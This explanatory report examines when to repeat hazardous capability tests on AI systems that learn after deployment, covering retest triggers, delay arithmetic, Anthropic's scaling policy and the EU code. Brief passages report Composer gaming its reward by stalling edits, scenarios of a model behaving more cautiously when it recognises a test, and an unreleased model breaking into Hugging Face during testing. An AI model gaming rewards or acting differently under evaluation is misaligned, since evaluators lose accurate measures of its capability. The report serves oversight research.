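# When to retest deployed AI systems that keep learning: triggers for repeating hazardous capability tests

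## Why a capability test goes out of date when a system keeps learning

Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer usually tests whether it can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or running a cyberattack. Government institutes sometimes run their own tests. A full assessment of this kind is called a hazardous capability test, and its result describes the system as it was when tested. Many systems now keep changing after release. They keep notes on earlier work, write reusable procedures for themselves and, in a few cases, are trained further on what their users do. As a system changes, the old result describes it less accurately. Full tests take too much time and money to repeat after every change, so a developer needs a rule for when to retest. That rule and the measurement it relies on are together called a reassessment trigger.

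### The test, the threshold and the margin

In a biological weapons test, specialists give the system increasingly sophisticated requests and judge how much dangerous help it provides. In a cyber test, evaluators might give the system tools and practice machines to break into. Developers also test versions with extra training and versions from before the safety training, since a system that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to fulfill it.

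How the developer responds to the result depends on a capability threshold, the level of a hazardous capability at which the developer's own policy or the law requires stronger safeguards. The safety margin is the distance between the last measured capability and that threshold. For example, if the threshold on a 100-task cyber test is 50 tasks solved and the system solved 30 before release, the margin is 20 tasks. Most real thresholds are described in words, such as "substantial help to a beginner", and experts can disagree about whether results meet them, so in practice the margin is a very uncertain judgement. A threshold crossing occurs when the system's real capability passes the threshold, whether or not anyone notices.

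### How a result expires

Fazl Barez describes the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). In the usual procedure, an institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. This works because the released model is the one that was tested. It also works for ordinary updates, because the developer trains a new version, gives it a new number and tests again, so the new version number is in effect the trigger for retesting.

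Barez then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose developer lets it learn from live use. At release it refuses to write malware and has only limited ability to help exploit known software flaws. Over six months it learns from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them, though nobody intended this or issued a new version. There is no natural point at which it becomes a new model, whether after a million conversations or ten million. Barez writes that the evaluation now has a "half-life". He gives no rate of decay and uses the term as a metaphor: the evaluation report loses accuracy gradually, with no date on which it becomes wrong.

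*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the assumption that a system stays fixed. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, where a turn is one exchange and a session is one conversation or run. The state includes whatever can affect the next output: earlier messages, stored memories, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every session and turn, so the distribution of answers depends only on $x$ and a test result from March still holds in June. If the state changes, the distribution of answers to the same input can change too. The states of two copies of the same release also diverge, because the copies have different users and tasks.

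Release testing makes some allowance for learning after release. Versions of the model with extra training stand in for what users might later do to it, and a wide safety margin leaves room for growth. Pacchiardi and colleagues grant that the aim is similar, but reply that such tests leave out the particular experiences of each deployed copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a further problem for agents with long memories. Evaluators can probably write an artificial store of memories as large as a real one, but it is much harder to fake months of entries in which one event led to the next.

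How quickly a test result goes out of date should depend on how far the system can change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. The paper expresses cautious optimism that release tests will remain good enough where learning is "sufficiently bounded" and takes the form of readable text. That seems right, but a developer would have to measure whether the learning is bounded enough.

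Output filters and monitors help with plainly harmful text, but they don't replace retesting. Developers calibrate them on the released version, so they have the same limitation as a capability test run on that version. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to miss some capabilities that a system acquires later, or to detect them too late.

### Three places where learning can happen

Continual learning here means any change in a deployed system's behaviour through experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort it by where the change sits.

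In-context learning happens within one session. For example, if a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the system leaves meat out of recipes later in that conversation, but the adaptation is gone when the session ends.

In storage-based learning, the weights stay the same, but the system can write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. For example, a chatbot might save the fact that a user is vegetarian and use it in a new conversation the next week. The store is called a memory store if it holds text or data like this, and a skill library if it holds reusable procedures, often executable code.

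Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, usually its weights. A common example is a coding assistant whose developer keeps training it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

Barez reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights, because anyone can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction matters less for testing than for repair, because a system that can break into a network has that capability whether it relies on its weights or on a saved script. The broader sense of the term, which includes changes to memories and tools, is therefore the useful one for deciding when to retest. Hazardous capability tests should also run with the system's memories and tools in place.

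At the end of 2026, in-context learning is standard in chatbots and agents, and storage is also widely used, as chatbot memory, agent skills and document search. Weight updates from live use are rarer. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, wrote in December 2025 that deployed language models learn mainly through their context, and that efficient methods for fine-tuning weights were still designed for an offline setting. In January 2026, Barez judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was "pretty far" off.

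Two months later Cursor, the maker of a popular AI code editor, described a product that does much of what CodeBot does. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company serves its coding model Composer to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions, and turns the users' responses into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model, and the whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

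Composer is a borderline case. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases, which are not continuous and autonomous in the sense they mean. Composer does arrive in discrete versions, and Cursor could in principle give each one to evaluators. But at the full pace of one version every five hours, there would be about 1,750 versions a year, and a hazardous capability test that relies on human specialists cannot be completed in five hours.

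Other companies are trying to train on each customer's work separately. The founders of Engram say on Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a model for each team by adding small sets of weights, called adapters, and that they work with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. The Microsoft 365 work is a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Jessy Lin, one of the founders, says that everybody is still waiting for the first proof of concept, an AI intern that people can teach over time and that really improves. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* (November 2026) advertises company-specific AIs that keep learning from real work by refining tools and skills as well as models.

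There is little evidence on whether the strongest general-purpose models learn from live use. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 has updated weekly from real-world use since early 2026. This could mean that the model itself learns from live use, or equally that engineers gather feedback and train a new version every week.

### Capability and propensity

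A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses, how honest it is, and how much it asks before acting. Both can shift as the system learns. When CodeBot learns exploitation techniques, its capability rises. Barez also imagines users pushing back on its refusals, often for good reasons, until it refuses less. That changes its propensity to refuse but may leave its knowledge unchanged.

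Composer's reward, for example, depended partly on the edits it made. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it never wrote could not count against it. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. The model could presumably still edit code perfectly well, so anyone who judged its ability by its editing rate would have wrongly recorded a loss of skill.

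Evaluators can observe only behaviour, which depends on propensity as well as capability, so a test score can misrepresent what a system is able to do. A system that refuses less will score higher on a careless test without having learned anything dangerous. One that has come to recognise test-like questions and answer them more cautiously, another of Barez's scenarios, will score lower than it should.

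Learning does not always increase a system's capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues list systems that lose accuracy as their context grows long, and systems that improve in one field while forgetting others. They also list cross-domain transfer, where improvement in one skill improves another that seems unrelated. For instance, including computer code in a language model's initial training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language. Transfer complicates retesting because a hazardous capability could grow in a system whose users never raise the hazardous subject.

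### The parts of a trigger

A reassessment trigger has three parts: a measured signal, a decision rule, and a test to run when the rule is met. A developer might count the entries in an agent's skill library (the signal), act when the count has doubled since the last full test (the rule), and then rerun the whole cyber assessment (the test). Without a rule, the developer is only monitoring the signal, and if nobody has named the test in advance, nobody is obliged to act when the rule is met.

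Barez asks for such triggers, tied to a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state, and says no mature ones exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues want monitors that forecast how a system will change as it learns. They consider testing after every learning step ideal but infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user.

The common compromise is to run a quick check often, perhaps after every update, and a full hazardous capability test only if the check crosses a set threshold. Doctors similarly use mammograms to decide who needs a biopsy. The quick check may be a probe, which is a short test whose score stands in for the full test's, or just a count. When it crosses the threshold, evaluators copy the system, switch off learning in the copy and test it. Switching off learning also addresses Barez's concern that a system that learns during testing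 could learn to pass the tests. The result gives a new measured capability and safety margin, and the signal restarts from there.

Cursor already has the frequent, inexpensive part of this arrangement. It runs Composer through its test suites before each release, but Jackson and colleagues describe the purpose as ruling out significant regressions. A check for regressions won't block a release because the model has gained a capability, and if the model has become better at finding exploitable flaws in software, the change may well look like progress.

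A false alarm in the cheap check leads to an unnecessary full test, which then clears the system, but when the cheap check misses a real gain, the full test is never run. If the cheap check catches 80% of real gains and the full test confirms 95% of those, the two together catch 76%. Even a perfect full test could not raise that above 80%.

### How to judge a trigger

The obvious measure is the share of real gains caught, though this depends on what counts as a gain. A sensible convention is to count a rise as material if it uses up, say, half the distance to the threshold.

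That share has to be weighed against the false alarm rate, which is how often the trigger fires when capability has not materially risen. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when checks are frequent. At Composer's fastest pace, a 2% false alarm rate would trigger about 35 unnecessary full tests a year.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a real change and the alarm. How much delay is tolerable follows from the margin. If capability grows steadily at rate $r$ and the margin is $m$, the threshold crossing comes after a time $m/r$. The alarm, the full test and the new safeguards all have to fit inside it:

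$$d + T + S < \frac{m}{r}$$

Here $d$ is the detection delay, $T$ the length of the full test and $S$ the time needed to put safeguards in place. If the system gains two tasks a week, it will use up the earlier margin of 20 tasks in ten weeks. If the full test takes four weeks and the safeguards take three, the trigger must fire within three weeks of the start of the rise. Nobody knows $r$ beforehand, and growth may not be steady.

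The cost of checking covers computing, staff time and access to data, and it depends heavily on how many different systems need a check. A single check is enough when all users share one set of weights and one memory store, but if each customer's copy learns separately, the developer must check every copy or accept that a sample will miss some.

The hardest standard for a signal to meet is that it predicts gains in hazardous capability, rather than only showing that something changed. For example, an agent's skill library can double in size because the agent has learned new ways to format spreadsheets. To test a signal against this standard, a developer needs many paired measurements of how far the signal moved and how far the full test score moved over the same period. These pairs are scarce because full tests are expensive. A developer who runs full tests only when the trigger fires will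 never learn about the gains it missed, so the developer also has to run some when it hasn't fired.

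## Retesting at fixed calendar intervals

The simplest trigger for retesting is a fixed schedule. The developer reruns the hazardous capability tests every three or six months, for example, regardless of what the system has done since the last round.

### How long a threshold crossing goes unnoticed

Let $T$ be the time from the start of one test to the start of the next, and $L$ the length of a test. (The inequality in the previous section used $T$ for the length of a test, which is $L$ from here on.) Evaluators copy the system when a test starts, so the result describes the system as it was that day. Suppose the system's real capability passes the threshold at a time $u$ after the latest copy. The next copy comes $T - u$ later and its result arrives $L$ after that, so the crossing goes unnoticed for $T - u + L$. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, $u$ averages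 $T/2$, which gives

$$\text{average delay} = \frac{T}{2} + L, \qquad \text{longest delay} = T + L$$

The longest delay occurs when the system crosses the threshold just after evaluators have copied it.

Six months is 26 weeks. With a three-week test, the average delay is 13 + 3 = 16 weeks and the longest is 29 weeks. Shorter intervals help, but less than one might hope:

| Interval | Tests per year | Average delay | Longest delay |
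|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 2 | 16 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 4 | 9.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |

The schedule in the last row requires 6.5 times as many tests as the first, but its average delay is still slightly under a third as long, because each test takes three weeks under either schedule. Evaluators would also spend three weeks out of every four testing.

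Ideally the stronger safeguards are in place before the crossing, and a schedule can achieve that if the developer acts when it sees the margin shrinking. With $m$, $r$ and $S$ as in the previous section, the condition is

$$T + L + S < \frac{m}{r}$$

In the earlier example, a margin of 20 tasks and growth of two tasks a week left ten weeks. The test takes three weeks and safeguards take another three, so tests would have to start less than four weeks apart. With the same margin and the same six weeks for testing and safeguards, a 26-week interval is short enough only if the system gains less than about 0.6 tasks a week. A developer that chooses a fixed interval is therefore assuming a maximum rate of growth, even if it hasn't written one down.

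### Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic has since changed the policy's timing rules several times and usually explained why, which makes it a useful case study.

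The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a three-month interval for retesting. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, tools and extra training. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated the models was low.

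Three days hardly matter by themselves, but Anthropic responded by doubling the interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Was that a good trade? It depends on how often a rushed test misses a crossing that has already happened. Suppose each test catches an existing crossing with probability $p$, independently of the others. On average $(1-p)/p$ tests fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another interval:

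$$\text{average delay} = \frac{T}{2} + L + T\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A perfect three-week test every 26 weeks gives an average delay of 16 weeks, as before. A test every 13 weeks gives the same delay if $p = 2/3$. So if the slower tests were perfect, the longer interval shortened the average delay only if rushed tests missed more than one crossing in three. The formula probably underestimates the rushed schedule's delay slightly, because a team that lacks the right prompting technique in March may well still lack it in June and miss the same crossing twice. Anthropic gave no estimate of $p$, which seems hard to measure without already knowing the model's real capability.

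The six-month rule had a second part. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a full assessment was due once a model had become "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. That meant either of two things:

- a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model had to do as well on automated tests in risky fields as if the earlier model had been scaled up to four times the training compute.
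- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and better scaffolds, the software around a model.

Anthropic counted the second kind of improvement in calendar time because it had no metric for its effect. This approach is relevant to systems that learn after release, because better prompts and scaffolds can make a system more capable without changing its weights. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so in principle it could require retesting a model whose weights hadn't changed.

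Anthropic wanted to finish the testing and the resulting decision within about a month of reaching either condition. Taking that month as $L$, the average delay under the six-month rule is about 17 weeks and the longest is about 30. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment earlier. For a model just below a threshold, the officer could also cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase, but the policy did not automatically shorten the six months for such a model.

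Other developers combined a fixed interval with a measure of growth. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The South Korean internet company Naver, in its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance increased sixfold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes a six-month reporting rule.

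Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The section on timing no longer includes a multiple of effective compute. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also does so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still first on the list when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

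The scheduled report is the important part of this arrangement for a system that learns in use. A model release triggers the first kind of off-cycle analysis, but an agent that has been building up skills since March isn't a new release. Unless someone at the company judges that its gains need earlier analysis, they would not be covered until the next Risk Report. Even then, Anthropic does not commit to rerunning every test for each report, or to testing deployed systems with the memories and skills they have accumulated.

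The delays can also be longer than "three to six months" suggests. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so a change the day after that date might not appear in public for about seven months, although the company could know much sooner. Uneven intervals also make the average wait slightly longer. If reports alternated between three-month and six-month gaps, two thirds of randomly timed crossings would fall in the longer gaps, and the average wait for the next report would be 2.5 months. If the same number of reports were spaced evenly, 4.5 months apart, the average wait would be 2.25 months.

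A scheduled assessment can also take place as planned and still miss a crossed threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August assessed the risks from AI that automates research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If so, the scheduled assessment covered the right models but missed the crossing. The formula represents the possibility of such a miss with a $p$ below 1.

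On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the announcement came in an amended prospectus and was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A threshold this hard to assess weakens any retesting trigger, because even a well-timed test may not settle whether the system has crossed it.

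### Equal intervals do not mean equal growth

A fixed interval limits how much capability can grow between tests only if growth is steady, and growth among new models has not been. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. Then in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous high of 169, as Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. That five-point rise equals more than four months of growth at the earlier rate. A half-yearly test of the best available model would have produced quite different results in the week before that release than in the week after.

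Growth can also speed up for longer periods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators had worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

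To keep the growth between tests constant, a developer would have to divide the interval by the speed-up. Six months would shrink to about 14 weeks at the central estimate, and to between 9 and 17 weeks across the confidence interval. Fourteen weeks is close to the three-month schedule that Anthropic gave up in 2024. The company's current schedule of three to six months allows a 14-week interval, but doesn't require shorter intervals when progress is fast.

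An example in version 3.4 makes the same point in terms of effective compute. In Anthropic's example, baseline progress multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, and doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81. At the baseline rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month rule would usually have triggered a test first. At the doubled rate, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and a developer with only the six-month rule would let effective compute grow ninefold between tests.

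METR's estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. At 1.1 times, a six-month interval would need to shrink by only a couple of weeks. But Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so an interval that suits today's rate could soon be too long.

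All these figures describe successive new models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable series for how fast a single deployed system learns from its work. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent with fixed weights and a growing skill library will improve by 14 points a year, or by twice that. In six months it might learn almost nothing, or it might learn one technique that matters a great deal for a cyber test.

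Time is a poor measure of a deployed system's experience. Suppose two customers use copies of the same agent, one for 50 tasks a week and the other for 5,000. After 26 weeks, the first copy has learned from 1,300 tasks and the second from 130,000, yet under a fixed schedule both are due for a retest on the same day. At its fastest pace, Cursor's Composer could go through more than 850 versions in that time. It could also stay unchanged for months if the company paused training, and its retest date would be the same in both cases.

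### When a calendar is worth using

The strongest argument for retesting at fixed intervals is that, unlike every other trigger, it does not depend on someone having chosen a signal that changes when hazardous capability rises. A scheduled test can find gains that did not change any monitored signal, including gains through cross-domain transfer, and so show which gains the other triggers missed.

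Fixed dates are also predictable, so a developer can book biological weapons specialists and outside evaluators, who are scarce, months ahead. Anyone with access to the records can see whether a test happened on time. Anthropic could report being exactly three days late because the policy named an interval. Compliance with its present off-cycle rule is harder to check because the company decides what counts as "significantly more capable".

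A fixed calendar is hard to game because the system can't influence the date and the developer can't postpone it by arguing that an update was minor. But a developer that knows the date can release a major update the day after, which brings the delay close to its maximum of $T + L$. The developer can also change the rule. Anthropic's first policy was ambiguous about how to count the interval, and the company clarified this in the same revision that lengthened the interval. A test done on time can also be a poor one. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

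Fixed intervals leave a blind period between test dates, and some of the tests find nothing new. If capability rises materially in only one interval out of five, a perfect detector would skip four out of five scheduled tests. A thousand separately learning copies on a half-yearly schedule would need 2,000 full tests a year, which no developer could staff with human specialists. If the developer tested only a sample, the delay formula would hold only for the sampled copies.

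For these reasons, a calendar seems most useful for setting the maximum time between tests, while some other trigger can prompt a test sooner. Suppose a detector catches 60% of crossings, with a full test result within five weeks on average, and a half-yearly schedule catches the rest after an average of 16 weeks. The combined average is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 16 = 9.4$ weeks. Quarterly testing alone gives nearly the same average, 9.5 weeks, but requires two more scheduled tests a year. The net saving from the detector is therefore two tests a year, minus however many it triggers. The longest delay would still be 29 weeks, for a crossing that occurs just after a scheduled test has begun and that the detector misses.

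## Retesting when tools, prompts or models are changed

A developer makes many of the changes to a deployed system itself, so it knows when they will happen. It might replace the base model, connect a web browser, or let an agent run code without asking permission. It might also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), switch on memory, let the model reason for longer, or allow customers to fine-tune it. Under a change-based trigger, the developer must decide at each of these changes whether to rerun the hazardous capability tests. The tests can also happen earlier than they would on a fixed schedule, because the developer can test a change before any user receives it.

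### How much configuration matters

The case for this trigger depends partly on how much a system's capability can change while its weights stay the same. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The same model in a chat window, with no way to run code, could describe an attack but not carry it out.

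In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models with different token budgets on two practice targets it had built. One was a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and the other was an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off in these tests. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

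If scores follow the logarithm of the token budget, each tenfold increase adds the same amount and each doubling adds about 30% of that amount. For example, if a system completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, going from 10 million to 20 million should add about 1.8 steps. A developer that has measured this slope can estimate how much of its safety margin a higher budget would use up, at least within the range it has tested.

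Newer models still raised performance more than larger budgets did in that study. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

Extra attempts have a similar effect to extra tokens. If a system solves a task one time in five, and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. That matters in hacking, where an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked. Some developers allow for extra tokens or attempts in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests, and scores based on five attempts in tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

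Tools and scaffolds are harder to measure on a single scale. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the way it worked with a computer. On 300 real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed to help a model search, view and edit files. A special interface probably adds less to current models, which need less help.

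Wei, Stroebl and colleagues made a comparison closer to hazardous capability in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), which examines how much an attacker with little money could improve a hacking agent. They tried more attempts, longer interactions, better prompts, a revised workflow and training the model on its own successes, which was the only method that changed its weights. With eight GPU-hours, the agent's score on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

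*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same benchmark gains as many such techniques. For most of the techniques surveyed, it was more than a fivefold increase. Anthropic's former rule required a full assessment after a fourfold increase. The comparison is loose, since each gain applies to particular benchmarks and two techniques used together may add much less than the sum of their separate effects. Still, a rule that required a retest for new weights but not for a new scaffold would be hard to defend.

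Version names are a poor guide to the size of a change. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* reports that OpenAI's score on hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The numbering suggested a minor update. Configuration alone cannot explain the jump, because the model changed.

### Keeping a change record

To use changes as a trigger, a developer needs a record of exactly what evaluators tested and exactly what users now have. It starts with a list of components:

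- the model version, including any adapters
- the system prompt and the scaffold
- each tool, with its permissions
- the memory feature, and a copy of what the memory store held on the test date
- limits on tokens, reasoning time and number of attempts
- who can fine-tune the model, and on what data

A company that builds on another firm's model needs to record the provider's changes too. *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, part of a security standard from the software security group OWASP, warns that hosted models may change behaviour without notice. It calls for logging the exact model identifier the provider returns. If the provider, version or routing changes, it also calls for a new security evaluation before high-risk use continues. Routing matters because a service may send some requests to a different model under the same public name.

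The next step is to compare the proposed configuration with the last one that had a full test. Suppose evaluators tested a coding agent in March without internet access and with a limit of two million tokens per task. In June the product team proposes three changes: adding a browser, raising the limit to ten million tokens and making the system prompt friendlier.

The developer then classifies each difference, mainly by whether the evaluators have already tested something at least as powerful. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators use the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Testing with generous settings reduces the need for later retests. If the March test had covered a browser and 20 million tokens, June's configuration would fall within the tested range, and the old result would still be a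 reasonable guide. However, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding better scaffolds and prompts.

A reasonable scheme for the final decision might look like this:

| Difference from the last fully tested configuration | Response |
|---|---|
| A tool removed, a limit lowered, or a setting inside the tested range | No capability test, with the reason on record |
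| A friendlier prompt, a modestly higher token limit, or routine fine-tuning | Cheap check of the old and new configurations on the same tasks |
| A new base model, untested internet access or code execution, memory across sessions, or fine-tuning by customers | Full hazardous capability test |

The June proposal falls in the last row because of the browser. If the team dropped the browser, a quick check would be enough, but the team would still run a full test if the check's result rose enough.

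Evaluators should test the whole proposed configuration together, because changes interact. A browser lets an agent read about a software flaw and a code tool lets it try an exploit, but an agent with both can go back to reading after a failed attempt. Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations, which is too many to test, so in practice evaluators should test the most capable one. That usually means turning every feature on, but a model can perform worse with a large set of tools, so evaluators may need to try a few smaller sets.

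The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes a similar division in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would trigger comprehensive assessments, while minor improvements would get a simplified assessment or none. The nonprofit examined 143 changelogs from five developers, dated October 2023 to January 2025, and found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, often through new features, stronger capabilities or wider deployment. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

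The first of those percentages covers a broad category that can include a phone app. If it applies to the 143 updates, about 87 could have raised risk, or roughly one a month for each company. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A developer that gave every such update a full test would be testing almost continuously, so many of these updates would have to be handled under the middle row of the table.

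### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed public rules. Developers can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission scheduled enforcement of the underlying obligations to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

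Measure 1.2 of the Code requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. A developer can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works) or affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools). It must justify its choice in its safety framework. Depending on the results, it then widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

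Measure 7.6 covers the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The European Commission's examples of possible causes include further training after release, additional tools, more inference compute, new integrations and serious incidents. If a deliberate change prompts the update, the developer must finish both the updated report and the full risk assessment behind it before offering the change on the market. It can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

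The Code also requires every Model Report to list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for updating the report. A developer could write, for instance, that its cyber assessment holds only while the agent has no unsupervised internet access, which would make turning on that access a trigger named in advance.

The Code adds a six-month deadline for a developer's most capable models on the market. The deadline does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model for every identified risk. To use the last exemption, the developer must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within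 a negligible margin of error.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company follows the Code, but its version of the first exemption is wider. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, with no mention of propensities or affordances. Suppose OpenAI gives an unchanged model a powerful new tool, which is the kind of change that a change record exists to catch. The first exemption is unavailable under the Code because the model's affordances have changed, but OpenAI could argue that it still applies under the framework's wording. That wording may just be a loose summary, and the Code's other grounds for an update could still apply.

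OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI's examples are:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones for internal use only
- significant changes in deployment conditions, such as fine-tuning access, released weights or major new features
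- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The last item is a little circular, because a developer has to measure an update to learn that its gain was unexpectedly large. Automated tests can solve this problem if the company runs them on every update, but the framework requires them only for models it already covers. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

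That text is from April 2025 and may change. In August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to unite its safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra in September, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

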